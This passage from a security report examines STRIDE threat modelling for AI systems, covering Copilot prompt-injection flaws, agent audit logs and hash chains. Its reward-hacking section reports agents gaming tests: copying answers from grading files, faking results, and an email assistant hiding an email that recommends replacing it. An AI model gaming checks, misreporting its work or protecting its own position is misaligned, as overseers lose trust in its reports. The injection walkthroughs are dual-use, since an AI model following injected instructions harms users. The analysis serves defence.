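| CVE-2026-48561 | July 2026 | Copilot | Command injection | Remote code execution | STAR Labs |
| CVE-2026-24301 (CoSnitch) | August 2026 | Copilot | Prompt injection through a link | Information disclosure | Microsoft |

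Microsoft called prompt injection "command injection" in 2023, but that is also the standard name for a conventional attack that slips commands into an operating system, so some rows may describe ordinary software flaws. The evidence for prompt injection is clearest for six of them: the two that mention AI, the GitHub Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and CVE-2026-48561. Action1's *CVE-2026-48561* explains that a malicious website could make the Edge browser on Android send prompts to Copilot without asking the user. For CoSnitch, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* connects the findings to the CVE number, and OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the link that carried the attack.

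Of the 15, 11 are currently categorized as information disclosure, two as remote code execution, and none as elevation of privilege. Remote code execution isn't one of STRIDE's six categories, but it would count as elevation of privilege under Shostack's teaching chart.

Microsoft does classify other Copilot flaws as elevation of privilege. One is CVE-2026-41106, whose listed cause is an open redirect, a web address that sends visitors to a site the attacker chooses. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-80098* (2026) records the same category for a flaw in how Copilot Studio checks digital signatures. Two examples with conventional causes are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that Microsoft classifies injections by what ultimately leaks or changes rather than by the access the attacker gained along the way.

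The three advisories from October 2025 are labeled less consistently. Microsoft first published CVE-2025-59252 and CVE-2025-59286 as spoofing, although both severity scores already showed a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. The description of the second still mentioned spoofing in November, according to ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-59286* (2025), but according to INCIBE's record, last changed in December, the flaw lets an attacker disclose information. The third, CVE-2025-59272, has one category in its title and another in its impact field. Classifying by effect evidently doesn't guarantee consistent labels, even within one company.

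Classifying an attack under a single impact category also leaves out part of it. In SearchLeak, a victim clicked a link, and Copilot treated text in the link as an instruction. It searched data that the victim had permission to see and sent the results out through Bing's image search. "Information disclosure" describes the harm and suggests closing the route through Bing. "Elevation of privilege" explains how someone who could only send a link could direct a search of the victim's data, which suggests limiting what a link can make Copilot do. A team designing an assistant needs both categories, because an attacker who loses one route out may find another.

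Microsoft's separate fields for cause and impact are still worth copying in a threat model. A team can record "prompt injection" as the cause, then list every STRIDE category that the assistant's current access makes possible. If the team later lets the assistant make payments, the cause stays the same but the list of effects grows, so the team should recheck the categories whenever it adds a tool.

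## What does repudiation mean for model outputs and agent actions?

Repudiation is a threat whenever someone can deny an action and nobody has the evidence to settle the dispute. Agents make such disputes more likely, because a request can pass through a user, an operator, a model and several tools before it results in an action. The category still gets little attention. For example, Microsoft's 2019 guide compares none of the attacks it describes to repudiation.

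### Four disputes

STRIDE's usual example is a person who says "I didn't send that email." Machine learning systems can give rise to at least four disputes, which need different records:

| Dispute | Example | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A user denies sending a request | A customer says that someone else told the bank's chatbot to transfer money | The authenticated account, the session, the exact request and the time |
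| A provider denies that its model gave an answer | A patient has a screenshot of a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose | The full prompt and answer, the versions of the model and system prompt, any retrieved documents, the sampling settings and the time |
| Nobody can tell whether a person or an agent acted | A shared folder disappears, and the log names Maria, whose assistant was running at the time | Separate identities for Maria and her assistant, tool calls and approvals |
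| Nobody can trace a behavior to its cause | A loan model starts rejecting everyone from one town | The model version behind each decision, and the data, code and settings that produced it |

Mauri and Damiani's definition of non-repudiation concerns only a model's outputs, so it covers the dispute over the patient's screenshot but not the other three. The deleted folder and the loan model can be serious problems even if everybody is honest.

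OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of 17 threats to agents, takes a broader view. Its "Repudiation & Untraceability" threat covers any agent action that people can't trace because of poor logging or opaque decisions. In two of its three scenarios, an attacker hides fraudulent payments or triggers a security agent's actions while leaving little trace. In the third, logging fails at a regulated company, which then can't show that its agent followed the rules. STRIDE's definition, which is about someone denying responsibility for an action, doesn't clearly include the third case, but a team would need much the same log for all three.

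### What to record

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines non-repudiation for agents. Under this definition, the team first chooses which actions to account for, such as tool calls, file writes and messages. For each action, the log must link the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs at the time, and the action's place in the order of events. Nobody, including the agent and its operator, should then be able to deny or alter any of these without a checker finding the altered entry.

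A log that covers tool calls but not approvals can show that Maria's assistant deleted the folder, but not whether she agreed to it. The log should also include the text she saw, because even an entry marked "approved" may not be enough if the assistant asked her to approve "tidying up".

The assistant also needs its own credentials. If it logs in with Maria's password, every log entry will show her name. The operator should keep a copy of retrieved documents, since a web page may change after the model reads it.

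appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* recommends giving each dataset and training run a unique identifier, so that a team can reconstruct how it made a model. These records help narrow down the cause of the loan model's rejections, but they don't show which examples caused them. To find out, the team might have to retrain the model without a suspected data source.

The patient, on the other hand, can't easily prove what the chatbot wrote, because the provider controls the log and anyone can fake a screenshot. If the provider signed each answer, together with the prompt and the time, and gave the patient a copy, the patient could prove it without relying on the provider's records.

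### Rerunning the model

Sending the same prompt to the same model again may not reproduce the original answer, because a language model usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the token it scores highest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the answers can differ even then.

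Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, then adds the resulting 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added, which affects rounding. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

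Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that running a small model's inputs in batches of 32 instead of one at a time changed the top token at about 1% of positions in one common number format. In a test on mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere. The effect can also disappear at some input lengths. With batches of eight, rounding affected the scores at 53.5% of positions when inputs were 384 tokens long, but at none when they were 512 tokens long. An auditor who tested only the longer inputs could wrongly conclude that the model always gives the same answer.

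Recording the random seed, the number that starts the random choices, isn't enough to guarantee the same output. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes only those choices, not the rounding in the model's calculations. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that answers still occasionally diverged across thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds.

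An operator can prevent the rounding differences with software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. In one test, 1,000 runs of a prompt produced 80 different answers with standard software and only one with the modified version, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this reduces the server's throughput by about 61.5%, so most operators would probably rather keep a good log.

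A different answer on a rerun doesn't show that the logged answer is false. An investigator could feed the logged answer back into the same model version and check whether each token scored highly, given the text before it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite evidence that when batching changes a token, the alternative is almost always among the top few candidates. A made-up answer might well fail this check, but passing it would show only that the model could have produced the answer, not that it did so for this user on that day.

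### A model's own explanation

Asking the model why it did something is even less reliable. The model generates the explanation as new text from its current context, which may no longer include the original conversation. The explanation may be wrong about how the model produced the earlier output or action, and an injected instruction can control the explanation.

A model's report of its own actions, such as the *STRIDE-AI* chatbot's claim to have created an administrator, isn't an audit record. An investigator can use such statements as leads but should check them against the logged tool calls.

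### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain makes changes to an existing log detectable by linking each entry to the one before. The link is a hash, a short code of the same kind as the checksums that protect a dataset. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, each log entry contains a sequence number, the previous entry's hash and its own hash.

In a toy version, each entry's hash is the last three digits of 7 × the previous hash + the entry number + the dollar amount. The first entry uses a previous hash of zero.

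| Entry | Event | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent receives an invoice for $900 | 7 × 0 + 1 + 900 = 901 | 901 |
| 2 | A manager approves $500 | 7 × 901 + 2 + 500 = 6,809 | 809 |
| 3 | The agent pays $900 | 7 × 809 + 3 + 900 = 6,566 | 566 |

Suppose someone changes the approval to $900 to hide the overpayment. The second hash should now be 209, but the stored value is still 809, so a checker notices the mismatch. The attacker can fix this by recalculating the second and third hashes, which gives a consistent chain ending in 366.

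To catch this, the company needs a copy of the original final hash, 566, stored where the attacker can't change it, such as in locked storage or a public log. The company could also use that copy to detect deletion of the third entry, which would otherwise leave a valid two-entry chain.

The toy formula is easy to cheat because it depends only on the amount and has just 1,000 possible results. *aiAuthZ* uses SHA-256, a standard hash function. Finding a different entry with the same SHA-256 hash is considered infeasible.

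### What signatures add

Anyone can calculate a hash, so a hash doesn't show who wrote an entry. A digital signature is better evidence because the signer creates it with a private key that nobody else should have, and other people can check it with the matching public key. If the manager signs the approval for $500, an attacker who controls the whole log can't produce a signed approval for $900.

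But neither hashes nor signatures reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent never logs its payment, the other entries still form a valid chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software detected all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

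OWASP advises signing agents' logs and making them immutable. In its own scenario of hidden payments, however, the attacker keeps some transactions out of the log, so signing would only authenticate an incomplete record.

It is therefore much easier to prove that an agent broke a rule than that it never did. One authenticated record of a forbidden payment can prove a violation, provided there is also a complete record of what the agent was allowed to do. To prove that the agent made no forbidden payments, the company needs independent records that would have shown one.

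*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes getting such records from the services that agents call. In the invoice example, the bank would sign a receipt for the $900, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. The owner could then find the payment even if the agent and its operator had hidden it. This works only with services that take part, and it wouldn't cover an agent that reads a file on its own computer.

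An operator may still control a log that is kept outside the agent's software. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an operator who keeps an audit log within its own systems still has to be trusted. A customer in a dispute with that operator may reasonably want a record held by someone else.

A signature also doesn't show why an agent acted. Suppose the invoice contained a hidden instruction to pay a stranger. The agent would sign the payment as usual, and the company could truthfully say that it never ordered the payment. Investigators would need the text of the invoice to understand what happened. Microsoft recommends that systems signal when untrusted data influences an output, but this is hard to do reliably. A log can show that the invoice was in the prompt without showing that it caused the payment.

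### The Aegis Protocol

*The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) proposes a security system in which agents sign their messages and prove that their actions comply with a policy. It lists the risks that remain in each STRIDE category. The entry for repudiation is "None assumed, as signatures are cryptographically binding."

This is true only in a narrow sense. While an agent's key is secret, its owner can't credibly claim that an outsider signed a message. But Adapala and Alugubelly list key compromise as a remaining risk under spoofing. Someone who breaks into an agent and steals its key can sign anything, so the owner can then deny signing a message, whether or not the denial is true.

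Their threat model also includes prompt injection, so they expect attackers to make genuine agents do things the agents' owners didn't want. The policy proofs may stop some of these actions. But a payment to a stranger could satisfy a rule about spending limits, and the agent would have both a valid signature and a valid proof for it.

Another gap is that a signature in Aegis links a message to a key, but not necessarily to a person or company that will answer for it, because an agent can create and control its own identity without a central registrar. Businesses could keep a separate record of who owns each agent. Without one, a victim of fraud might know which key signed a payment but not whom to sue.

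Adapala and Alugubelly tested Aegis in a simulation with 10,000 spoofing attempts and 10,000 policy violations, none of which succeeded. Their simulated attackers never changed tactics, and they simulated the overhead of the cryptography instead of running the cryptography itself. They didn't test repudiation, so the results don't support the claim about it, which would be better stated as "low, if the keys are safe and the log is complete".

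### Copilot's missing log entries

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how easily a log can be incomplete. When a user asks Copilot to summarize a file, the company's audit log should show that Copilot opened the file for that user. Copilot has its own type of log entry, so an investigator can tell whether Copilot or the user opened the file.

On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that the entry was sometimes missing. He found that he could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he explains that he found the flaw by accident while trying to trigger log entries to test a product. Other people had therefore probably caused gaps by accident too. An employee about to join a competitor could also have used the trick to read files without leaving a record.

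Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which told him on August 2 that it would release a full fix on August 17. Microsoft rated the flaw Important but didn't give it a CVE number. By Korman's account, it first said this was because customers didn't need to install anything, then said it gives such flaws CVE numbers only when they are Critical. On August 14, it told him it didn't plan to notify customers.

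According to Korman, the security researcher Michael Bargury had disclosed the same problem to Microsoft about a year earlier. heise online's article *AI assistant* also reported that Microsoft had known for months and hadn't informed customers. The OECD added the case to its list of AI incidents as *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025). However, Korman's post is the main source for Microsoft's replies.

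Microsoft's decision not to tell customers is hard to defend. The automatic update to Copilot protected future logs, but it couldn't restore entries that Copilot had never written. A company that had used its log to clear an employee of reading certain files, or to show a regulator who had seen patients' records, had good reason to want to know that the log might be wrong.

A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because nobody altered a log entry. The file store's own log might have helped, if it recorded Copilot's reads independently. A tester could also ask the assistant for a known file in many different ways and check that each request leaves an entry.

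Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that Microsoft's tool for building agents also failed to log some administrative changes from at least August 29 to September 25, 2025. These included changes to how agents were shared, how users logged in and whether logging was on. Teams therefore need to test that their systems log changes to an agent's settings as well as its actions.

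### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, the log must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who checked the results.

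Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Article 19* (Mishcon de Reya). *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change this period.

These duties aren't in force yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and the present dates are:

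| Systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

A system on the market before its date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030.

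The appliedAI Institute notes that the EU AI Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Article 12 also doesn't require signatures, hash chains or independent copies, so a provider could probably comply with a log that would be weak evidence in a dispute with that provider. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and many ordinary office assistants may not qualify. A company that needs an accurate record of who read its files therefore can't rely on the Act to require one.

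### Full logs and privacy

The log that would best settle disputes is also a serious privacy risk, because it contains users' questions, the documents the model retrieved and the model's answers, any of which may include medical records or passwords. A thief who copies it may get more data than by breaking into any one of the original systems. Storing, protecting and reviewing detailed logs also takes time and money.

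Data protection law sometimes lets people demand that a company erase their data, but simply deleting an entry from a hash-chained log would break the chain. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, describes the six-month minimum for keeping logs as a "legal baseline", but the Act allows data protection law to override it.

*aiAuthZ* deals with this by encrypting the private contents and calculating each entry's hash from a digest (a hash of the contents). When the retention period ends, the system wipes the encrypted contents, logs that it did so, and keeps the digest, the decision and the rest of the entry. The chain remains valid, and the company can still prove that an agent asked to do something and that the system allowed or refused it.

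The digest can leak information if the contents are short. Someone who suspects that a wiped field held a diagnosis could calculate the digest of every common diagnosis and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before calculating the digest prevents this, as long as the system later deletes that value too.

*Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts the contents by default and lets the owner reveal single events. A company could show a court the entry for one disputed payment without exposing its other customers' requests. This only works while the contents still exist. If the provider has wiped its log by the time the patient complains about the dangerous dose, the digest can't be used to recover the answer. It can only confirm an exact copy, if the patient saved one.

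## Which machine learning failures fit none of the six categories?

A failure fits STRIDE if an attacker violates one of the six security properties of some part of the system. Many machine learning failures don't fit. Sometimes there is no attacker, and sometimes a person or a model does harm using only the access the operator meant to give them.

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug. If the dose came from medical documents that someone had altered, the failure is tampering. If the model made the dose up, the failure fits none of the six categories, although the patient is in just as much danger.

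This test is stricter than the 1999 STRIDE memo, which also counted unintentional harm as a threat. But if the test did not require an attacker, a team could call almost any bug tampering or denial of service, and the label would do little to help the team choose a defence.

### Failures without an attacker

Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintentional failure as one where a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". They marked all six unintentional failures as compromising "Safety of the system", which isn't one of the properties that STRIDE threats violate.

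The table shows the most plausible STRIDE category for each failure and what a team might overlook by using it. It also includes bias and hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true.

| Failure | Example | Most plausible category | What the category hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want | Tampering with the score | The score may reward the wrong thing |
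| Side effects | A robot moving a box knocks over a vase | Tampering with the surroundings | The robot's reward covers only the box |
| Distributional shift | Agents that learned to avoid lava in a simulation fail when the lava moves slightly | Denial of service | Training covered too few situations |
| Natural adversarial examples | A model misreads an ordinary, unaltered picture | Spoofing a class | The picture isn't imitating anything |
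| Common corruption | Fog, noise or a change in brightness makes a classifier much less accurate | Tampering with the input | Fog has no permissions to take away |
| Incomplete testing | A team tests for altered stop signs, but not for a sign that the wind has knocked down | Denial of service | The fault is in the test plan, which isn't on the diagram |
| Hallucination | A chatbot invents a court case | Tampering with the answer | Nobody altered the answer |
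| Bias | A model works less well for one group of people | Denial of service to that group | The service is running normally |

An attacker who adds artificial fog to someone else's stored images is tampering with them, and write permissions might prevent it. Real fog can degrade an image just as badly, but no attacker is involved, so permissions can't prevent it. The team has to train and test the model on foggy images, or make a car that uses the model slow down when its camera images are unclear.

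Bias comes closest to fitting a category, denial of service. Microsoft's current rules for reported flaws describe unfairness partly as "reduced quality of service" for some groups, and STRIDE's definition of denial of service includes degrading service to users. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, give an example that looks even more like denial of service. A chatbot replaces the staff who help people apply for welfare, but it understands only the standard form of the language. The people who most need welfare speak a colloquial form, so they can't use the service.

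Calling this denial of service would at least put it on the team's list of threats. But the team would probably then check whether the chatbot is running and how fast it replies, and find nothing wrong. Its average accuracy could look good too. If 95% of applicants speak the standard form and the chatbot understands 99% of their requests, but only 70% of everyone else's, it understands about 97.6% overall. The team would have to measure each group separately to notice the problem.

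Tan and colleagues argue that software risk assessment has mostly considered harm to the organization that develops the software, not to the communities it affects. In one list of 64 software risks that they cite, only two concern users. STRIDE covers threats to users' data and their access to a service, but analysts apply it to parts of the system, so someone whom a street camera mistakes for a criminal may not appear on the system diagram.

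### Abuse of legitimate access

People can also make a model do a job its owner never intended. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who got an image classifier to count squares by sending it specially crafted queries. The researchers also imagined a spammer who opens accounts by using a photo service to solve captchas, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

Elevation of privilege is the most plausible category, because the spammer uses the service in a way its owner never agreed to. But the spammer only sends a picture and reads the label, as any customer may. Classifying this misuse as elevation of privilege also draws attention to the photo service, while most of the harm falls on the websites that receive the spam accounts.

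Marshall and colleagues treat repurposing as an abuse scenario and say that a team is more likely to disable the offender's account than to open a security incident. They still rate its severity as high, which suggests that they think the harm can be serious.

The example of a deepfake generator built on a face recognition service combines two problems. If outsiders got in through weak access controls, this is ordinary spoofing or elevation of privilege, and stronger authentication would help. But a paying partner could build the same app and pass every check. In that case, the operator needs terms that forbid such apps, a way to find out what partners build, and the ability to cut off access quickly.

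### Harmful content and NIST's misuse category

Information disclosure is an imperfect label for a model explaining how to make a weapon. It is fairly plausible, since Microsoft's rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content concern information "not readily available publicly". But the model may have pieced the instructions together from many public sources, in which case no confidential document has leaked and locking up any particular data store wouldn't have helped. The label doesn't fit hate speech at all, because hate speech reveals nothing.

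Microsoft lists 11 kinds of content problem, including hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, election misinformation and unfairness. It decides whether a report is in scope partly by how detailed the answer is. The content can result from malicious use or a malfunction, so these rules don't always require an attacker.

The list doesn't clearly cover the invented drug dose, though, because false content counts under "Information Integrity" only if someone created it to deceive. Microsoft does say that its categories aren't exhaustive.

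*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, deals with misuse differently. It groups attacks on predictive models, such as classifiers, by whether the attacker wants to harm availability, integrity or privacy. For generative models it adds a fourth objective, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use. These restrictions include safety training and system prompts.

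This gives jailbreaks a clear place, which STRIDE usually doesn't. The analyst only has to decide whether the attacker got around a restriction, not whose data or permissions the attacker violated. Vassilev and colleagues don't divide the category by type of misuse, because similar techniques work whatever the attacker wants the model to produce.

But the category requires someone to get around a restriction, and nobody has done so if a model answers a dangerous question the first time a user asks. Vassilev and colleagues also leave out flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy.

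| Case | STRIDE | NIST | Microsoft's current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model explains how to make a weapon after a jailbreak | Usually none | Misuse enablement | Content issue if the information is hard to find elsewhere |
| A model explains it without a jailbreak | None | None | The same |
| A paying partner builds a deepfake generator | None | Misuse enablement only if the partner gets around a restriction | Possibly a content issue |
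| A model invents a drug dose | None | Out of scope | Not clearly covered |

NIST's fourth objective therefore covers one important case that STRIDE misses, but not harmful answers in general. Microsoft's content rules cover more of these answers, but a list of bad outputs helps a team less in working out what might cause them.

### Overreliance

A wrong answer often does harm only because somebody believes it. Microsoft calls this overreliance, and its 2026 guidance covers such accidents. Users may also think a model is more capable than it is, or assume it has safeguards it lacks.

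Suppose a model summarizes 1,000 contracts and gets 20 of them wrong. A lawyer who checks every summary and spots 90% of the errors misses two. After months of good summaries, the lawyer checks only one in ten and misses about 18 of the 20 errors, even though the model is no worse and the system's diagram is unchanged.

Spoofing is the most plausible category for a lawyer's misplaced trust in a model's summary, because a fluent model can seem like an expert. But the model can seem reliable without impersonating anyone, and proof of identity, the usual control for spoofing, might even make the lawyer trust it more. Linking each claim in the summary to the relevant clause would be more useful, because the lawyer could then check it quickly.

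### Harmful conduct by the model itself

An agent can also do something harmful that no user or outsider asked for. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models as agents on tasks such as searching logs and making programs run faster. Each task had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts. The agents exploited these shortcuts in anywhere from 0% of runs, for two Claude models, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

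DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, exploited shortcuts in only 0.6% of runs. After pretraining, R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning, while V3 was trained mainly on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning therefore probably encouraged the shortcuts, though the two models' later training may have differed in other ways.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. The model found a file in the grading system that listed the answers and copied them in two steps.

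Three of Thaman's six categories of shortcuts have names that sound like STRIDE threats: leakage, tampering and denial of evaluation. A team could treat the agent as an attacker and record these as information disclosure, tampering and denial of service. Unlike calling fog tampering, using these labels leads to controls that work. When Thaman protected the grading files, restricted what the agents could read and checked each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents still completed about as many tasks.

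Treating the agent as an attacker is less helpful for the most common kind of shortcut, in which the agent skipped required work and faked the result. This kind made up 31% of the exploits. R1-Zero, for example, was supposed to train a model and measure its accuracy, but it wrote plausible figures into the report and submitted an empty file as the model. It had permission to write both files, so access controls alone wouldn't have stopped it. The grading system had to recalculate the results to catch it.

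Such behavior isn't always a misunderstanding. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a test in which o3 had to write a fast program. It planned to find the answer the scoring system had already calculated and return that. METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

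These models are now old, but the problem persists. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested a group of newer coding models on hard programming tasks, and nearly all tried to find the answer instead of working it out.

An agent can also pursue a good score without breaking any access rule. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) told a customer service agent to send customers a link for rating the conversation. The agent could improve its ratings by leaving out the link when a customer was angry. In another test, an email assistant could tell the user to ignore a colleague's email that recommended replacing the assistant with a better one.

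Every frontier model tested exploited its instructions at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with more reinforcement learning for reasoning did so 32% to 170% more often.

A team could call the email assistant's behavior information disclosure in reverse, or denial of service to the colleague, but neither label would help it find a useful permission to change, because deciding which emails the user can ignore is the assistant's job. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues detected the behavior by measuring how much more often the assistant hid an email about replacing it than a similar email about replacing a different product. A team could run the same kind of test before release.

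### Should a security method leave these failures out?

Many of these are safety or quality problems, and there is a good case for keeping them out of a security method. A STRIDE analysis can already involve several hundred questions. Security engineers may know little about dialects or drug doses, and experts in those subjects have their own ways of testing. A team that lists every way a model can be wrong as a threat may have less time for stolen passwords and exposed databases.

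Attackers can cause many of these failures deliberately. They can take down the stop sign that the wind might have knocked over, search for ordinary pictures that a model misreads, or fill a training set with biased text. They can also exploit overreliance. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers who control a model's answers can abuse the trust that users and businesses place in it.

Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of showing an unwanted behavior, some prompt can trigger it. Therefore, training that only makes the behavior rarer can't rule out an attack. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million ordinary conversations. A quality team might accept that rate, but an attacker who finds the right prompt may get the dangerous answer almost every time. The result doesn't show that such a prompt is easy to find, and Vassilev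 and colleagues note that testing can make an attack harder.

Attackers can sometimes exploit a failure that is otherwise harmless. Suppose a coding assistant occasionally recommends a software package that doesn't exist. This usually wastes a few minutes of a programmer's time. But an attacker who notices the invented name can publish a malicious package under it, and the next programmer who takes the advice will run the attacker's code. STRIDE covers this attack as elevation of privilege, but a team is unlikely to foresee it unless someone has told them that the assistant invents package names.

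It therefore makes sense for safety and quality staff to fix these failures, as long as they tell the security team about them. The security team can then check whether an outsider could cause each failure or profit from it. An outsider may well be unable to do either with the welfare chatbot's failure, but the applicants it can't understand would still lose access to the service, so someone outside the security team has to be responsible for checking that it works for them.

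## Should STRIDE gain a category or be paired with a second list?

For a product built on a language model, the best choice is probably to keep STRIDE for the whole system and use a short second list for the model. The alternatives are to keep the six categories and teach analysts new examples, to redefine the categories, or to add a seventh. Researchers and companies have tried all four, but there is little evidence for any of them.

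### Keeping the six categories

People who keep STRIDE's six categories think the categories still work if analysts know what the new attacks look like. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* sorts attacks on AI infrastructure, interfaces and models into these categories and argues that a classic framework helps organizations understand novel threats.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, used STRIDE to look for flaws in the code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer. They found three main trust boundaries: where the user's input enters, where the agent hands work to tools, and where it contacts outside services. At each boundary they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation follows, and which code stands between the two.

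The answers led to five categories of flaw. Two came from tampering, because untrusted text can enter a prompt and untrusted data can steer a tool. A check for one wouldn't catch the other. The five categories left out repudiation, which concerns logs, and most denial of service, which is visible only when the program runs.

They then wrote automatic checks based on 229 published flaws in OpenClaw and tested them on 217 flaws published later. With one scanning tool, the new checks caught 66.8% of the later flaws, compared with 21.7% for the tool's standard checks, but the new checks also raised many false alarms on live code. This is good evidence for teaching examples but weaker evidence for STRIDE, since most of the improvement may have come from the 229 known flaws.

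Examples also go out of date. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods to a real system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The only method that missed prompt injection combined STRIDE with older attacks on machine learning, such as model inversion and evasion. The other two were ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, a tool by von der Assen and colleagues.

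The STRIDE-based method may not have missed prompt injection entirely. It included evasion, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe as manipulating outside input to change a model's behavior or bypass the intended processing, and a hostile email does much the same. The researchers counted only clear matches, so an analyst might have found the attack under another name. Still, having a name for it seems to help. After reading the results, one of the system's developers called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

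### Redefining the categories

A team can also keep the six letters but change what they mean. Mauri and Damiani did this by rewriting the security properties. *STRIDE-AI*, the 2026 framework, gives each letter one AI threat:

| Original category | New meaning |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a model |
| Tampering | Poisoning data or a model |
| Repudiation | Losing the ability to trace an output to its source |
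| Information disclosure | Model inversion |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion |
| Elevation of privilege | Bypassing the model's safety training |

The argument for giving STRIDE's categories new meanings is that the old ones describe flaws in predictable software, while a model can fail because of the statistics of its training data. The new meanings are easy to memorize, but they replace broad questions with narrow ones. A team that asks only whether someone could impersonate the model may forget that an attacker could pose as the user's boss.

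The team also still needs the ordinary meaning of each term for the rest of the system, so each one now has two meanings. A reader who sees "elevation of privilege" in a report can't tell whether a chatbot swore at someone or an outsider took over a server.

### ASTRIDE's extra letter

Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRIDE*, keep all six categories and add "A", for AI agent-specific attacks. It has four main kinds of threat:

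- prompt injection
- context poisoning, which plants false or hostile material in the agent's memory or working text
- unsafe tool invocation, in which the agent uses a tool in a harmful way
- reasoning subversion, which steers the agent's decisions

ASTRIDE is also a tool that generates threat models from diagrams. The user supplies a diagram of an agent's architecture, and three vision-language models each produce a list of threats, with the affected component, severity and a mitigation for each threat. Other software combines the lists into one prompt for gpt-oss, an OpenAI reasoning model, which resolves conflicts between them and writes the final threat model.

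To train the vision models, Bandara and colleagues automatically generated about 1,200 diagrams with labelled threats. They used two-thirds for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing. They mainly measured loss, which is how far a model's predictions are from the labelled answers. Loss was up to three times as high on the validation diagrams as on the training diagrams. They acknowledge that this suggests overfitting, meaning the models may have partly memorized their training examples.

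Bandara and colleagues also compare the output of two models before and after training. One model found only a prompt injection risk before training and added context poisoning and unsafe tool invocation afterward. This is an improvement on that diagram, but it doesn't show how often the models miss threats or invent them. The paper concludes that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification", but it reports no accuracy figure, despite having about 200 test diagrams. They also didn't run the trained models without the extra category, so the evaluation can't show whether "A" helps.

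### Is "A" a kind of violation?

Each of the original categories corresponds to a security property that an attacker violates. "AI agent-specific attacks" only tells a team where to look, and most of what it contains already has a place in STRIDE:

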